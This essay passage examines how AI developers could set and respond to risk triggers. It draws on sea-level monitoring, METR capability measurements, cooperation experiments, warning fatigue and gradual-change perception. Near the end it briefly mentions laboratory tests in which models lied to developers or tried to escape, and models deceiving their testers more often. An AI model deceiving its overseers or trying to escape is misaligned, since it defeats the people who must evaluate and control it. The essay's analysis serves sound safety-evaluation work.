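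Pacific Grove, California, considered a simpler rule. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions reports that the city's draft coastal plan included a trigger of more than three inches of sea-level rise, averaged over a year, above a 2020 baseline. Averaging over a year removes most of the effect of individual storms but not the effect of El Niño, so a single warm year could fire the trigger and the next year could seem to cancel it.

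The Netherlands monitors a wider set of indicators. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes the system for the Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the country from floods and secures its fresh water. A Signal Group of ten experts looks for changes that could require a new decision. They prefer indicators with little noise to ones that resemble the harm. Global sea level, for example, is less noisy than the level on the Dutch coast. They also planned to track the alarms that precede the closing of a storm barrier, because alarms are more frequent than closures and should make a trend detectable sooner. Stakeholder reviews showed that people needed an overview of the indicators, and the reasons for choosing them, before they would accept the system. The programme was inspired by the ten indicators of the Thames Estuary flood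 study in England. It merged its lists for floods and water supply and separated the indicators it must monitor from those that only help analysts interpret them.

Haasnoot and colleagues also match the strength of the evidence to the size of the action. They measure strength by the chance that an apparent trend is just normal variation. A chance below 5 percent makes the trend a strong signal, 5 to 15 percent a moderate one, and up to 25 percent a weak one. A weak signal can justify research or preparation, while a large investment such as a new flood defence normally needs a strong one. But if a defence takes 20 to 30 years to build and the harm from being late is severe, a weak signal may be enough, especially if projections support it. In some cases, they add, waiting for even a weak signal takes too long, and people have to decide before any signal arrives. By 2018 the Dutch experts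 had seen early signs that the sea might rise faster than planned. The programme responded with more research and did not change its building schedule.

For AI, this supports asking for stronger evidence before a long pause than before adding filters or outside review. The exception is a pause that would come too late if the developer waited for strong evidence. In the invented example, a company that began preparing on a weak signal would start around the second quarter, three quarters before the ratio reached 2.

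### Few readings and a short ruler

Coastal planners have advantages that AI evaluators lack. Tide gauges record the sea every hour, and the same gauge works at any plausible height. Everyone also agrees about the direction of change. An AI company releases a few important models a year, and each yields one slow, expensive reading. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model long after its release or skip it altogether.

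Those results use the *time horizon*, the best-known measure of what AI can do without help. METR gives a model many software tasks and records how long each one takes human experts. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval reflects how much the estimate varies when METR randomly resamples the tasks.

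The problem was worse with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that it had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set of test tasks includes few very long ones, and the human completion times for those are often guesses. Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the set, so METR had little evidence of how much further its abilities went. Repeating the tests wouldn't help, because the model would succeed at nearly all of them again.

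The interval for Opus 4.6 can be converted into time in the same way as the error bars in the invented example. Its upper end is about 12 times its lower end, or a little over three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about 15 months of progress. At the slower rate Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, it is nearly two years. A trigger set at, say, a 40-hour horizon would have fired at once under "act unless ruled out". Under "act when shown", it would not have fired until there was a much more capable model or a better test.

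The scale is uneven even within its range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. As a result, AI progress can appear to speed up when models are only crossing an easy part of the scale.

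In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much METR's results depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the tasks alike changes the level but barely changes the trend, so a trigger tied to the doubling time would be safer than one tied to a number of hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend.

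Evaluators can widen the range of what they measure by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and its full title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

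The new tasks give scores some room to rise again, but those scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the old tasks, and a cumulative sum needs readings on one scale. The update also gives at least two answers to how capable the model is. If a threshold concerns AI that automates research, the results on checkable tasks suggest it is close, while the results on judgment suggest it isn't. More precise error bars on either set of tasks wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

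### When nobody knows where the edge is

The example so far has had one company and one rule. In practice, several developers share the danger, and each would rather the others slowed down. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects this kind of cooperation. They had climate change in mind but didn't mention it to their participants.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Germany played a game for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 10 chips at 10 cents each and up to 10 more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged their own share, but neither was binding.

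With a known threshold of 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, only one group reduced its chance of the loss at all, to 93 percent. On average, players proposed a total of 166 chips and bought 77.

If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, the group needs 15 more from the tenth. Holding back one expensive chip would save that player 95 cents and cost them €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. No player gains by buying it, even though they all want the group to be safe.

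The same calculation predicts that cooperation will hold only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges.

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups that made certain of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
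|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18 percent |

In the 145 to 155 game, the six other groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss, but no group escaped it in the 140 to 160 game. As evidence gets better, cooperation may therefore improve very little at first, then sharply once the evidence is good enough.

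A later experiment softens this result. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six, with a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups got a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Groups without a warning had a 42 percent chance of avoiding disaster, against 90 percent for groups that knew the threshold. Narrowing the range to within 30 percent of its midpoint did not help, leaving a 38 percent chance. Narrowing it to within 10 percent reliably increased contributions and raised the chance to 61 percent, although with so few groups the improvement in that chance could have been luck. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning contributed enough to be certain of safety, which would have taken about $2 more per person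 than the group average. The paper also points to earlier work in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold.

The participants were students playing for small sums, all equally rich and equally exposed, with nobody to punish a broken pledge. AI companies differ in all of these ways, but the temptation seen in the experiments is real. If a company can't tell how near the danger is, each month it delays reduces the risk only slightly, while the harm from falling behind is immediate. Rivals in the same position reason the same way. The 1.5 to 2.8 interval would be far too wide for the students to cooperate around.

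The experiments concern a threshold in nature, though, whereas people choose where to set a trigger. Anthropic has publicly set its trigger at 2, although nobody knows at what pace of progress AI becomes dangerous. If all the leading developers agreed to act at a stated reading on a stated instrument, and would suffer for not doing so, their situation would resemble the game with a known threshold, even if the real danger lay elsewhere. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson from the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It succeeded because countries outside it faced trade restrictions, and it didn't depend on fear of a precise tipping point. Their formula also implies that larger penalties make up for vaguer evidence. With a loss of €30 instead of €15, cooperation should survive a range of up to about 31 chips, which would include the 135 to 165 game. They haven't tested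 that prediction, and a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's has no such penalty.

### What would settle the question

Evaluators could check much of the dispute about noise with existing data. They could take the scores for every model since 2024, apply each of the three rules using only what people knew at the time, and publish the dates on which each rule would have fired. They could then compare the original estimates with later, better ones. If the later estimates fall outside the original 95 percent intervals much more than one time in twenty, the error bars are too narrow and the rules are less reliable than they look.

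A harder test would use cases with a known answer. A developer could give evaluators a series of its older models with some left out or the release dates altered, so that only the developer knew the true change of pace. A trigger on acceleration would be workable if the evaluators could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three readings, but too slow for anything except preparation if they usually needed eight.

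People would also need to know how long the responses take. Developers could publish the time and money that each safeguard required, which would replace the invented value of C with a real one and show how early a signal has to come. Some responses, such as security against the most capable state hackers, take longer than any plausible warning would allow. No choice of confidence level will help with these, and the developer has to start before the trigger fires.

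## Whether repeated warnings lose their force

The cost-loss rule allows many false alarms only if people keep responding to warnings. When people respond less, this is usually called *warning fatigue*, a term that covers three different problems. In *disbelief*, people stop trusting warnings because earlier ones came to nothing. In *overload*, they receive more warnings than they can handle, whether or not they trust them. In *resignation*, they believe the warnings and could act on them but no longer do, because the danger has come to seem ordinary or acting seems pointless.

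### Three in four tornado warnings are false

Tornado warnings are useful for studying whether people stop believing repeated warnings. About three-quarters of those issued by the US National Weather Service are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. This share varies between places, so researchers can compare them.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of local warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. False alarms and warning lead time had effects of about the same size on casualties, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives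 just by warning more readily to catch more tornadoes.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues conducted 804 telephone interviews soon after 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked what people did when they heard a warning, which casualty counts don't show. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. They estimate that each additional ten percentage points in the false-alarm rate reduced the odds of acting by about 18 percent. But only 11 percent of the households they tried took part, and they urge caution about the result.

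People's impressions of how often warnings were false did not predict whether they acted. About 65 percent rated false alarms as very rare (1 or 2 on a ten-point scale), although more than half of warnings were false in most of the counties. If false alarms discouraged these people, they did so without people knowing how common they were. Another possibility is that forecasters in some counties warn about weaker storms, and residents look at the sky and reasonably stay where they are.

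*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto) found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, 58 percent expected to be more likely to heed the next warning, though 44 percent expected to be more critical of it.

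These results are weaker evidence about behaviour, because people are poor judges of what they will do in an emergency. The comparison was also harder to make, because on average about 87 percent of warnings in the respondents' counties were false, and about 30 percent of respondents lived where every warning had been. If people stop believing warnings at a lower false-alarm rate than that, the surveys would miss it. Together, the three studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies.

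The reasons for false alarms may matter as much as their number. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35 percent described a warning that nobody had good cause to give, and a few accused forecasters of lying. The Weather Service has no routine way to tell the public that a warning was false, or why, so people have to guess which kind they heard. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington state where sirens repeatedly sounded for no reason. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else had come.

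### Telling people the odds

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more events. US tornado forecasters have done this. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, one expert explains that their skill had not changed but their threshold for warning had risen. A laboratory experiment compared raising the threshold with stating how likely the danger is.

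LeClerc (2014) gives the full account in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students played managers who decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting minimised expected costs whenever the chance of freezing was 20 percent or more. LeClerc varied the probability of freezing at which a computer recommended salting. Some students saw the temperature forecast and the computer's advice, others also saw the probability of freezing, and a control group saw only the forecast. LeClerc analysed the choices of 354 students after excluding those who seemed not to take the task seriously.

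| Computer advises salt at | Share of its advice that was a false alarm | Freezes it caught, of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 68 percent | 18 | 1.05 | 1.06 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20 percent | 64 percent | 16 | 1.11 | 1.20 | $1,050 | $991 |
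| 30 percent | 60 percent | 12 | 1.10 | 1.23 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40 percent | 53 percent | 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | $1,042 | $997 |

A compliance score of 1.20 means that students' choices matched the advice 20 percent more often than the controls' did. Students who got the most false alarms followed the advice less than those at the 20 percent threshold. But raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability to the advice at the 20 percent threshold improved both compliance and decisions, and may have slightly raised trust. At the 40 percent threshold, students reported trusting the computer at least as much as other groups did, yet they followed it less, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezes. A developer that judged its alarms by how much people say they trust them could therefore overestimate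 how often people will follow them.

The experiment appears in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). In a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. The experiment covers only false-alarm rates between 53 and 68 percent. Each student also learned the next day, in the game, whether the roads had frozen, which is quicker feedback than anyone gets on a warning about AI.

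In related experiments, though, students who saw probabilities salted less than others when the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23 percent, even though salting was worth the cost. They seem to have thought a one-in-five chance was too small to act on. For catastrophes, the cost-loss rule may call for action at 2 percent, and people would probably find a probability alone even more reassuring at that level.

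### Too many alarms at once

Hospital monitors beep when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range, and also when a sensor comes loose. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days in five intensive care units in San Francisco, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent of them false.

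Those numbers show how often the monitors sounded but not whether staff responded more slowly as a result. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured response times in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. They logged 396,011 alarms, about 85 percent of them from sensor faults. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm an urgent alarm, such as a stopped heart, and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one, such as a moderately fast pulse.

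An extra 100 alarms an hour added less than a second to the median response time for urgent alarms, but about 21 seconds for less severe ones. Staff had apparently kept their attention for the most important alarms, which had their own sound and had to be silenced at the bedside. This is the best evidence here that separate alarm levels can keep frequent minor alarms from slowing the response to urgent ones. However, Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were real, and they measured when staff pressed a button, which doesn't show whether the patient was treated.

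Slow responses to alarms can be sensible. In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) found that nurses in a children's hospital took more than ten minutes on average to respond, but fewer than 1 percent of the alarms called for any action. If nurses interrupted their work for every alarm, their other patients would suffer. Slow responses become dangerous when nurses can't tell which alarms call for action.

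### When people believe the warning and stay put

Resignation is harder to detect, because a weaker response can have several other causes. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS*, a study of evacuation messages, reports that phone connections in the warned area fell by 80 percent within 90 minutes of the first alerts and that later messages had less effect. The later messages may have had less effect partly because people who had already left could not leave again.

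Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak tried to rule out such explanations in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, using the timing of more than 3,000 air-raid alerts sent to Ukrainians through a smartphone app. Another version of the research, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, reports that people moved quickly to shelter at first, then did so less and less. Neither the accuracy of the alerts nor smarter sheltering habits accounted for the decline. People responded least after living under a long state of emergency. The researchers estimate that responding to alerts prevented 35 to 45 percent of civilian casualties, and that a sustained response would have prevented another 8 to 15 percent of civilian casualties in the later period.

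This is the most worrying result for anyone designing a trigger, because better accuracy would not have prevented it. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* describes a similar pattern. Israelis had grown used to missile attacks and saw them less as a personal risk, possibly because missile defences reassured them, but they still expected a war to be terrible.

### Israel in May and October 1973

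Intelligence officers often cite Israel's experience in 1973 as proof that a false alarm can lead to disaster. That spring, reports suggested that Egypt would attack Israel in May. Israel's defence minister and military chief of staff prepared the army for war, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack unlikely. No attack came. When Egypt and Syria massed their forces again in October, Zeira still thought war unlikely, but they attacked. In the familiar account, the expense of the May preparations had made leaders reluctant to mobilise again, and the false alarm had raised Zeira's standing.

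Historians dispute the first half of that story. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* argues from records of the time that Israel called up reserves in May for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not because of the war alarm. The other steps, such as updating plans, concerned the medium and long term. If so, Israel never paid for a full response to a false alarm, and that cost can't explain its hesitation in October.

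Leaders took some action in October too. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line the day before the war, which Even regards as risk management. Israel's defence depended on the reserves, but mobilising them was the expensive step, and full mobilisation did not begin until the morning of the attack.

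The failure to tell leaders that analysts disagreed may have mattered more than fatigue. On the eve of the war, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Their directorate's review listed the ominous signs but concluded that war was improbable, and the political and military leaders who received it didn't know that most of these analysts disagreed. Had they known, they could have weighed the danger for themselves. One case with a disputed cause can't settle whether false alarms breed disbelief, but it shows how a single confident estimate can keep analysts' warnings from leaders.

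### Seven years of warnings about AI

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages, and the complete one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some researchers had accused the company of seeking publicity, and people who regard later warnings as hype still bring up the episode. But it was not a false alarm, because OpenAI had described a possible danger without predicting that it would occur, and had taken a modest precaution while it looked for evidence.

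The warnings of 2023 were broader. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no major laboratory did. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

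The Pew Research Center has asked American adults for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in late 2022 and 52 percent by August 2023, and it stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025. The increase can't be attributed entirely to the letters, because ChatGPT also reached the public in those months. The figures are evidence against a quick loss of interest, since concern held steady for two years in which no catastrophe occurred.

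Attention rose again in 2026 during a run of safety incidents, resignations and calls for a slowdown. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), published in Time, described the industry's "growing alarm" and its struggle to turn warnings into action.

So far, attention to AI has grown more than it has faded, which fits Grace's account of slowly accumulating concern better than Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that each new sign will seem like old news. But the comparison with tornadoes is loose. Tornadoes stay much the same from year to year, whereas AI improved greatly between 2019 and 2026, so each warning had more evidence behind it than the last. If progress stalled for several years, the same warnings might well start to lose their force. Pew's question also can't measure resignation, because a person who has given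 up hope of influencing AI would still answer "concerned".

### How often a trigger can afford to fire

Fatigue makes each false alarm more harmful, and the cost-loss rule can include that harm. Suppose again that protection costs 1 and an unprepared catastrophe costs 50, and that a real danger will come later if this alarm proves false. If each false alarm makes people one percentage point less likely to respond to that later danger, it adds an expected loss of 0.5 (1 percent of 50). The probability at which acting becomes worthwhile then rises from 2 percent to about 3. If the loss of response is five percentage points, it rises to nearly 7 percent. Acting at that threshold would still mean accepting about 14 false alarms for every real one, so moderate fatigue is a reason to raise the threshold somewhat but a poor argument for waiting until the danger is certain.

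The calculation is less reassuring for low-cost actions. If protection has a cost of only 0.1, acting is worthwhile at a probability of 0.2 percent without fatigue, but only at about 1.2 percent if each false alarm still reduces response by one point. The loss from reduced response is then five times the cost of the action. Triggers for low-cost actions can safely fire often only if their alarms also reduce trust less.

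Repeated warnings may lose their force. Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when a tornado warning proved false, and no more anger than before, but sheltering for half an hour is a small burden. None of these researchers varied the burden of acting to test its effect on trust, and salt always cost $1,000 in LeClerc's study.

It is safer to choose actions that don't depend on people continuing to pay attention. If a rule switches on a filter, the filter works as well after the fiftieth alarm as after the first. Extra tests need only a few staff and no public announcement. A developer can therefore let alarms trigger these actions often, even when nine in ten are false, provided it logs them so that outside reviewers can check. An alarm meant to get governments, rivals or the public to make sacrifices works only if they believe it, so it should be rarer than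 routine alarms and look different from them, as urgent hospital alarms do.

Stating probabilities would help with the public alarms and with near misses, which some people read as a narrow escape and others as proof that the system is safe. A developer whose model came close to a threshold could publish its estimated probability that the model had crossed it, along with the range of views among its staff. Anthropic's public August report left out this kind of uncertainty.

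The number should come with the rule's recommended action, because the students who did best had both. When there is a small chance of a very large harm, comparing the risk with its normal level might also convey how serious it is, as when doctors tell smokers how many times more likely they are to get lung cancer. But LeClerc warns that such comparisons can make people overcautious. In a later salting experiment with 286 students, those who saw plain probabilities made better decisions on ordinary nights than those who saw comparisons with a typical winter night.

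People also need a reason to believe a stated probability. Forecasters can check whether roads freeze on about one in five of the nights when they gave a 20 percent chance. AI developers have no such record, so their probabilities are only careful opinions until there are enough outcomes to check them against.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The Weather Service's higher warning threshold creates a natural experiment. Researchers could interview people soon after tornado warnings, as Trainor and colleagues did, in counties where the share of false alarms has fallen sharply and in similar counties where it hasn't. If false alarms cause disbelief, people in the first group should now shelter more often. If sheltering hasn't changed, the earlier link probably reflected something else about the counties.

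Two variations of LeClerc's experiment could address questions more relevant to AI. One would raise the false-alarm rate to 90 or 98 percent, the range that the cost-loss rule recommends for catastrophes. The other would give some players a cheap response and others an expensive one, then test whether both groups still act on the same later warning.

For AI, surveyors would need to question the same people before a prominent warning, soon after it, and again a year later. They should ask whether people believe the warning, whether they follow AI news less because there is too much of it, and whether they think anything can be done. A drop in belief would suggest that people had come to doubt the warnings, while steady belief with less hope would suggest resignation. Developers could also publish a log of every trigger that fired, how long staff took to respond, and what they later concluded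 about the danger. If staff took longer to respond to serious alerts as well as minor ones, the company would have a fatigue problem, even if staff said they were still vigilant.

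## Whether gradual change goes unnoticed

A danger that grows in small steps may never set off an alarm. The usual illustration is a frog that leaps out of hot water but stays in water that warms slowly, until it dies. *A Creepy World* (2014), a paper on tipping points, presents this story as fact. Nineteenth-century physiologists who tested it got conflicting results, and in the best-known test, the frogs that stayed put were ones whose brains Friedrich Goltz had removed. Zoologists who have since warmed frogs by about a degree a minute saw them grow restless and jump out if they could.

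The evidence about people is better, though one of the best-known experiments has not held up.

### Odd weather becomes normal in about five years

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long unusual temperatures remain remarkable to people. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week were about the weather. They compared each week's temperature with a baseline, the county's temperature in the same week of the year between 1981 and 1990. Counties had warmed or cooled by different amounts since then, so the researchers could compare places where a week was equally unusual against the baseline but recent temperatures had been different.

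People posted more about a cold week when it was colder than the reference. But in counties where such weeks had been unusually cold for more than five years running, the extra posts disappeared. The effect faded even faster for hot, humid weeks, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

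Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted to the cold, for instance by buying warmer coats, so that it no longer bothered them. They scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme weeks made those posts gloomier, even after five to ten years of exposure. So people had stopped remarking on extreme weather that still made them unhappy.

The researchers then applied this moving standard to 40 simulations of the century's climate under high emissions. The warming was very large compared with 1981 to 2010 but barely above zero compared with the moving standard. By that standard, the weather would have seemed cooler than normal in about a quarter of years.

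The number of posts is an imperfect measure of what people notice, because someone may know that winters have changed and have nothing new to say about it. But the study does show that public comment, which politicians respond to, can fade while the harm continues.

### News that comes in small pieces

Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014), in *Frog in the Pan*, found that even investors, who have money at stake, are slow to absorb gradual news. They studied *momentum*, the tendency of shares that have done well over the past year to keep outperforming shares that have done badly. Momentum can be a sign that prices had not yet caught up with the news.

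Two shares can both gain 20 percent in a year by different routes. One creeps up on most days, while the other gets its whole gain from a few big jumps. Da and colleagues separated the two with a simple score:

ID = sign of the year's return × (share of days the price fell − share of days it rose)

A share that rose over the year, with gains on 60 percent of days and losses on 40 percent, scores −0.20, which indicates that news arrived steadily in small pieces. A share that rose over the year with gains on 45 percent of days and losses on 55 percent scores +0.10, which indicates a few large pieces of news. Over the next six months, buying past winners and selling past losers earned 5.94 percent among the shares with the steadiest news and lost 2.07 percent among those with the least steady news.

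The gains after steady news lasted about eight months and did not reverse afterwards, as they would have if investors had overreacted. Professional analysts also made larger forecasting errors about these companies. The effect was weaker for companies with heavy press coverage, although such companies also differ in other ways.

This is the strongest evidence that small steps in themselves slow people's reactions, because it compares shares with similar total gains. However, prices did catch up after some months. That delay may not matter much to an investor with a diversified portfolio, but it could span several model releases for an AI developer.

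### An experiment that did not hold up

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, seemed to show the same thing about cheating. In their first study, 76 people saw pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve somebody else's estimate of the amount. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, with a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 fine. Half the participants saw honest estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while the other half saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same level. In the last six rounds both groups saw identical estimates, but the group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of them, against 24 percent in the other group.

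The result was widely cited, and Da and colleagues used it to support their own idea, but it should no longer count as evidence. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication had failed to confirm the results and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors account for their joint papers. Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reports four other experiments with results that contradict the idea that people become corrupt gradually, though these concern people's own conduct, not whether they notice other people's.

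### Too much reaction as well as too little

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied when people underreact to change and when they overreact. Participants watched a computer draw balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones, and participants had to judge whether it had switched. They were told how different the urns were and how likely a switch was, so the researchers could calculate the right answer.

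Suppose the first ball is blue. If the red urn is 60 percent red, the blue urn is 60 percent blue and the chance of a switch is 2 percent, the probability that a switch has happened is about 3 percent. If the urns are 90 percent red and 90 percent blue and the chance of a switch is 10 percent, the probability is 50 percent. Someone who answered 20 percent in both cases would overreact in the first case and underreact in the second.

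In the experiments, people focused on the balls they saw and paid too little attention to the process that produced them. So they overreacted most often when signals were noisy and change was rare, and underreacted most often when signals were precise and change was frequent. AI combines noisy tests with frequent changes in ability, and the experiments give no clear prediction for that mixture. They do suggest that if the tests improved, people would give the better results too little extra weight.

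Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people's standards can also become stricter. Participants saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rare for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical proposals for scientific studies became rare, people rejected ambiguous proposals they would have accepted earlier. Warning participants about the change did not prevent this, nor did asking them to be consistent or paying them for it.

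When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became *less* likely to call a given dot blue. This is the relevant result for a growing danger, because if models deceive their testers more and more often, a grader who works from memory may gradually stop counting the milder cases as deception. But the main effect also appeared when blue dots became rare abruptly, so slowness was not the cause. People were comparing each dot with others they had seen recently, much as Twitter users compared the weather with that of recent years.

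### Each model compared with the last

AI evaluators have an advantage over all these participants because they keep records of what earlier models did, but the records help only if evaluators use them. Developers usually present a new model by comparing it with the previous one, which can miss a large change that builds up over several models.

Suppose each new model scores 10 percent higher than the last on some test, and each score has a standard error of about 10 percent. The gain from one model to the next is smaller than the error in measuring it, and would be clear at 95 percent confidence only about one time in ten. The expected gain over the original model is large enough to be clear by the third release after the original. By the eighth, the score has more than doubled, but an evaluator who compared each model only with the one before it could have reported "no clear change" nearly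 every time.

Moore and colleagues found that people judge weather against a moving standard that reaches back at least two years. A standard like that would not hide progress in AI. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, a two-year-old model can do tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as a current model can, so it would be surprising if people who remembered the AI of two years ago saw no change. Progress can go unnoticed when people compare each model with one from a few months before, as companies encourage them to do in release announcements.

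A calmer reaction can also be the right one. People sometimes stop worrying about an ability because they have seen it in use and learned that it does little harm. A trigger that ignored this would keep firing at dangers that had turned out to be small. Several milestones that once seemed alarming have passed with little or no action, though not all for the same reason.

The GPT-2 case comes closest to real adaptation. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the model's staged release. That was a fair reason to worry less about GPT-2, but a much weaker one for its successors, which write far better.

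A 2023 open letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but companies have since trained many such systems without pausing. No catastrophe has followed, which is some evidence that the first models beyond GPT-4 were not catastrophic. For most of those models, however, this evidence came only after the companies had decided to go further.

The laboratory tests in which models lied to their developers or tried to escape look most like a shifting baseline, because each new case seemed only a little worse than the one before. Observers would have good reason to stop worrying about such behaviour if they had learned that it would be harmless in a more capable model, but they haven't learned that.

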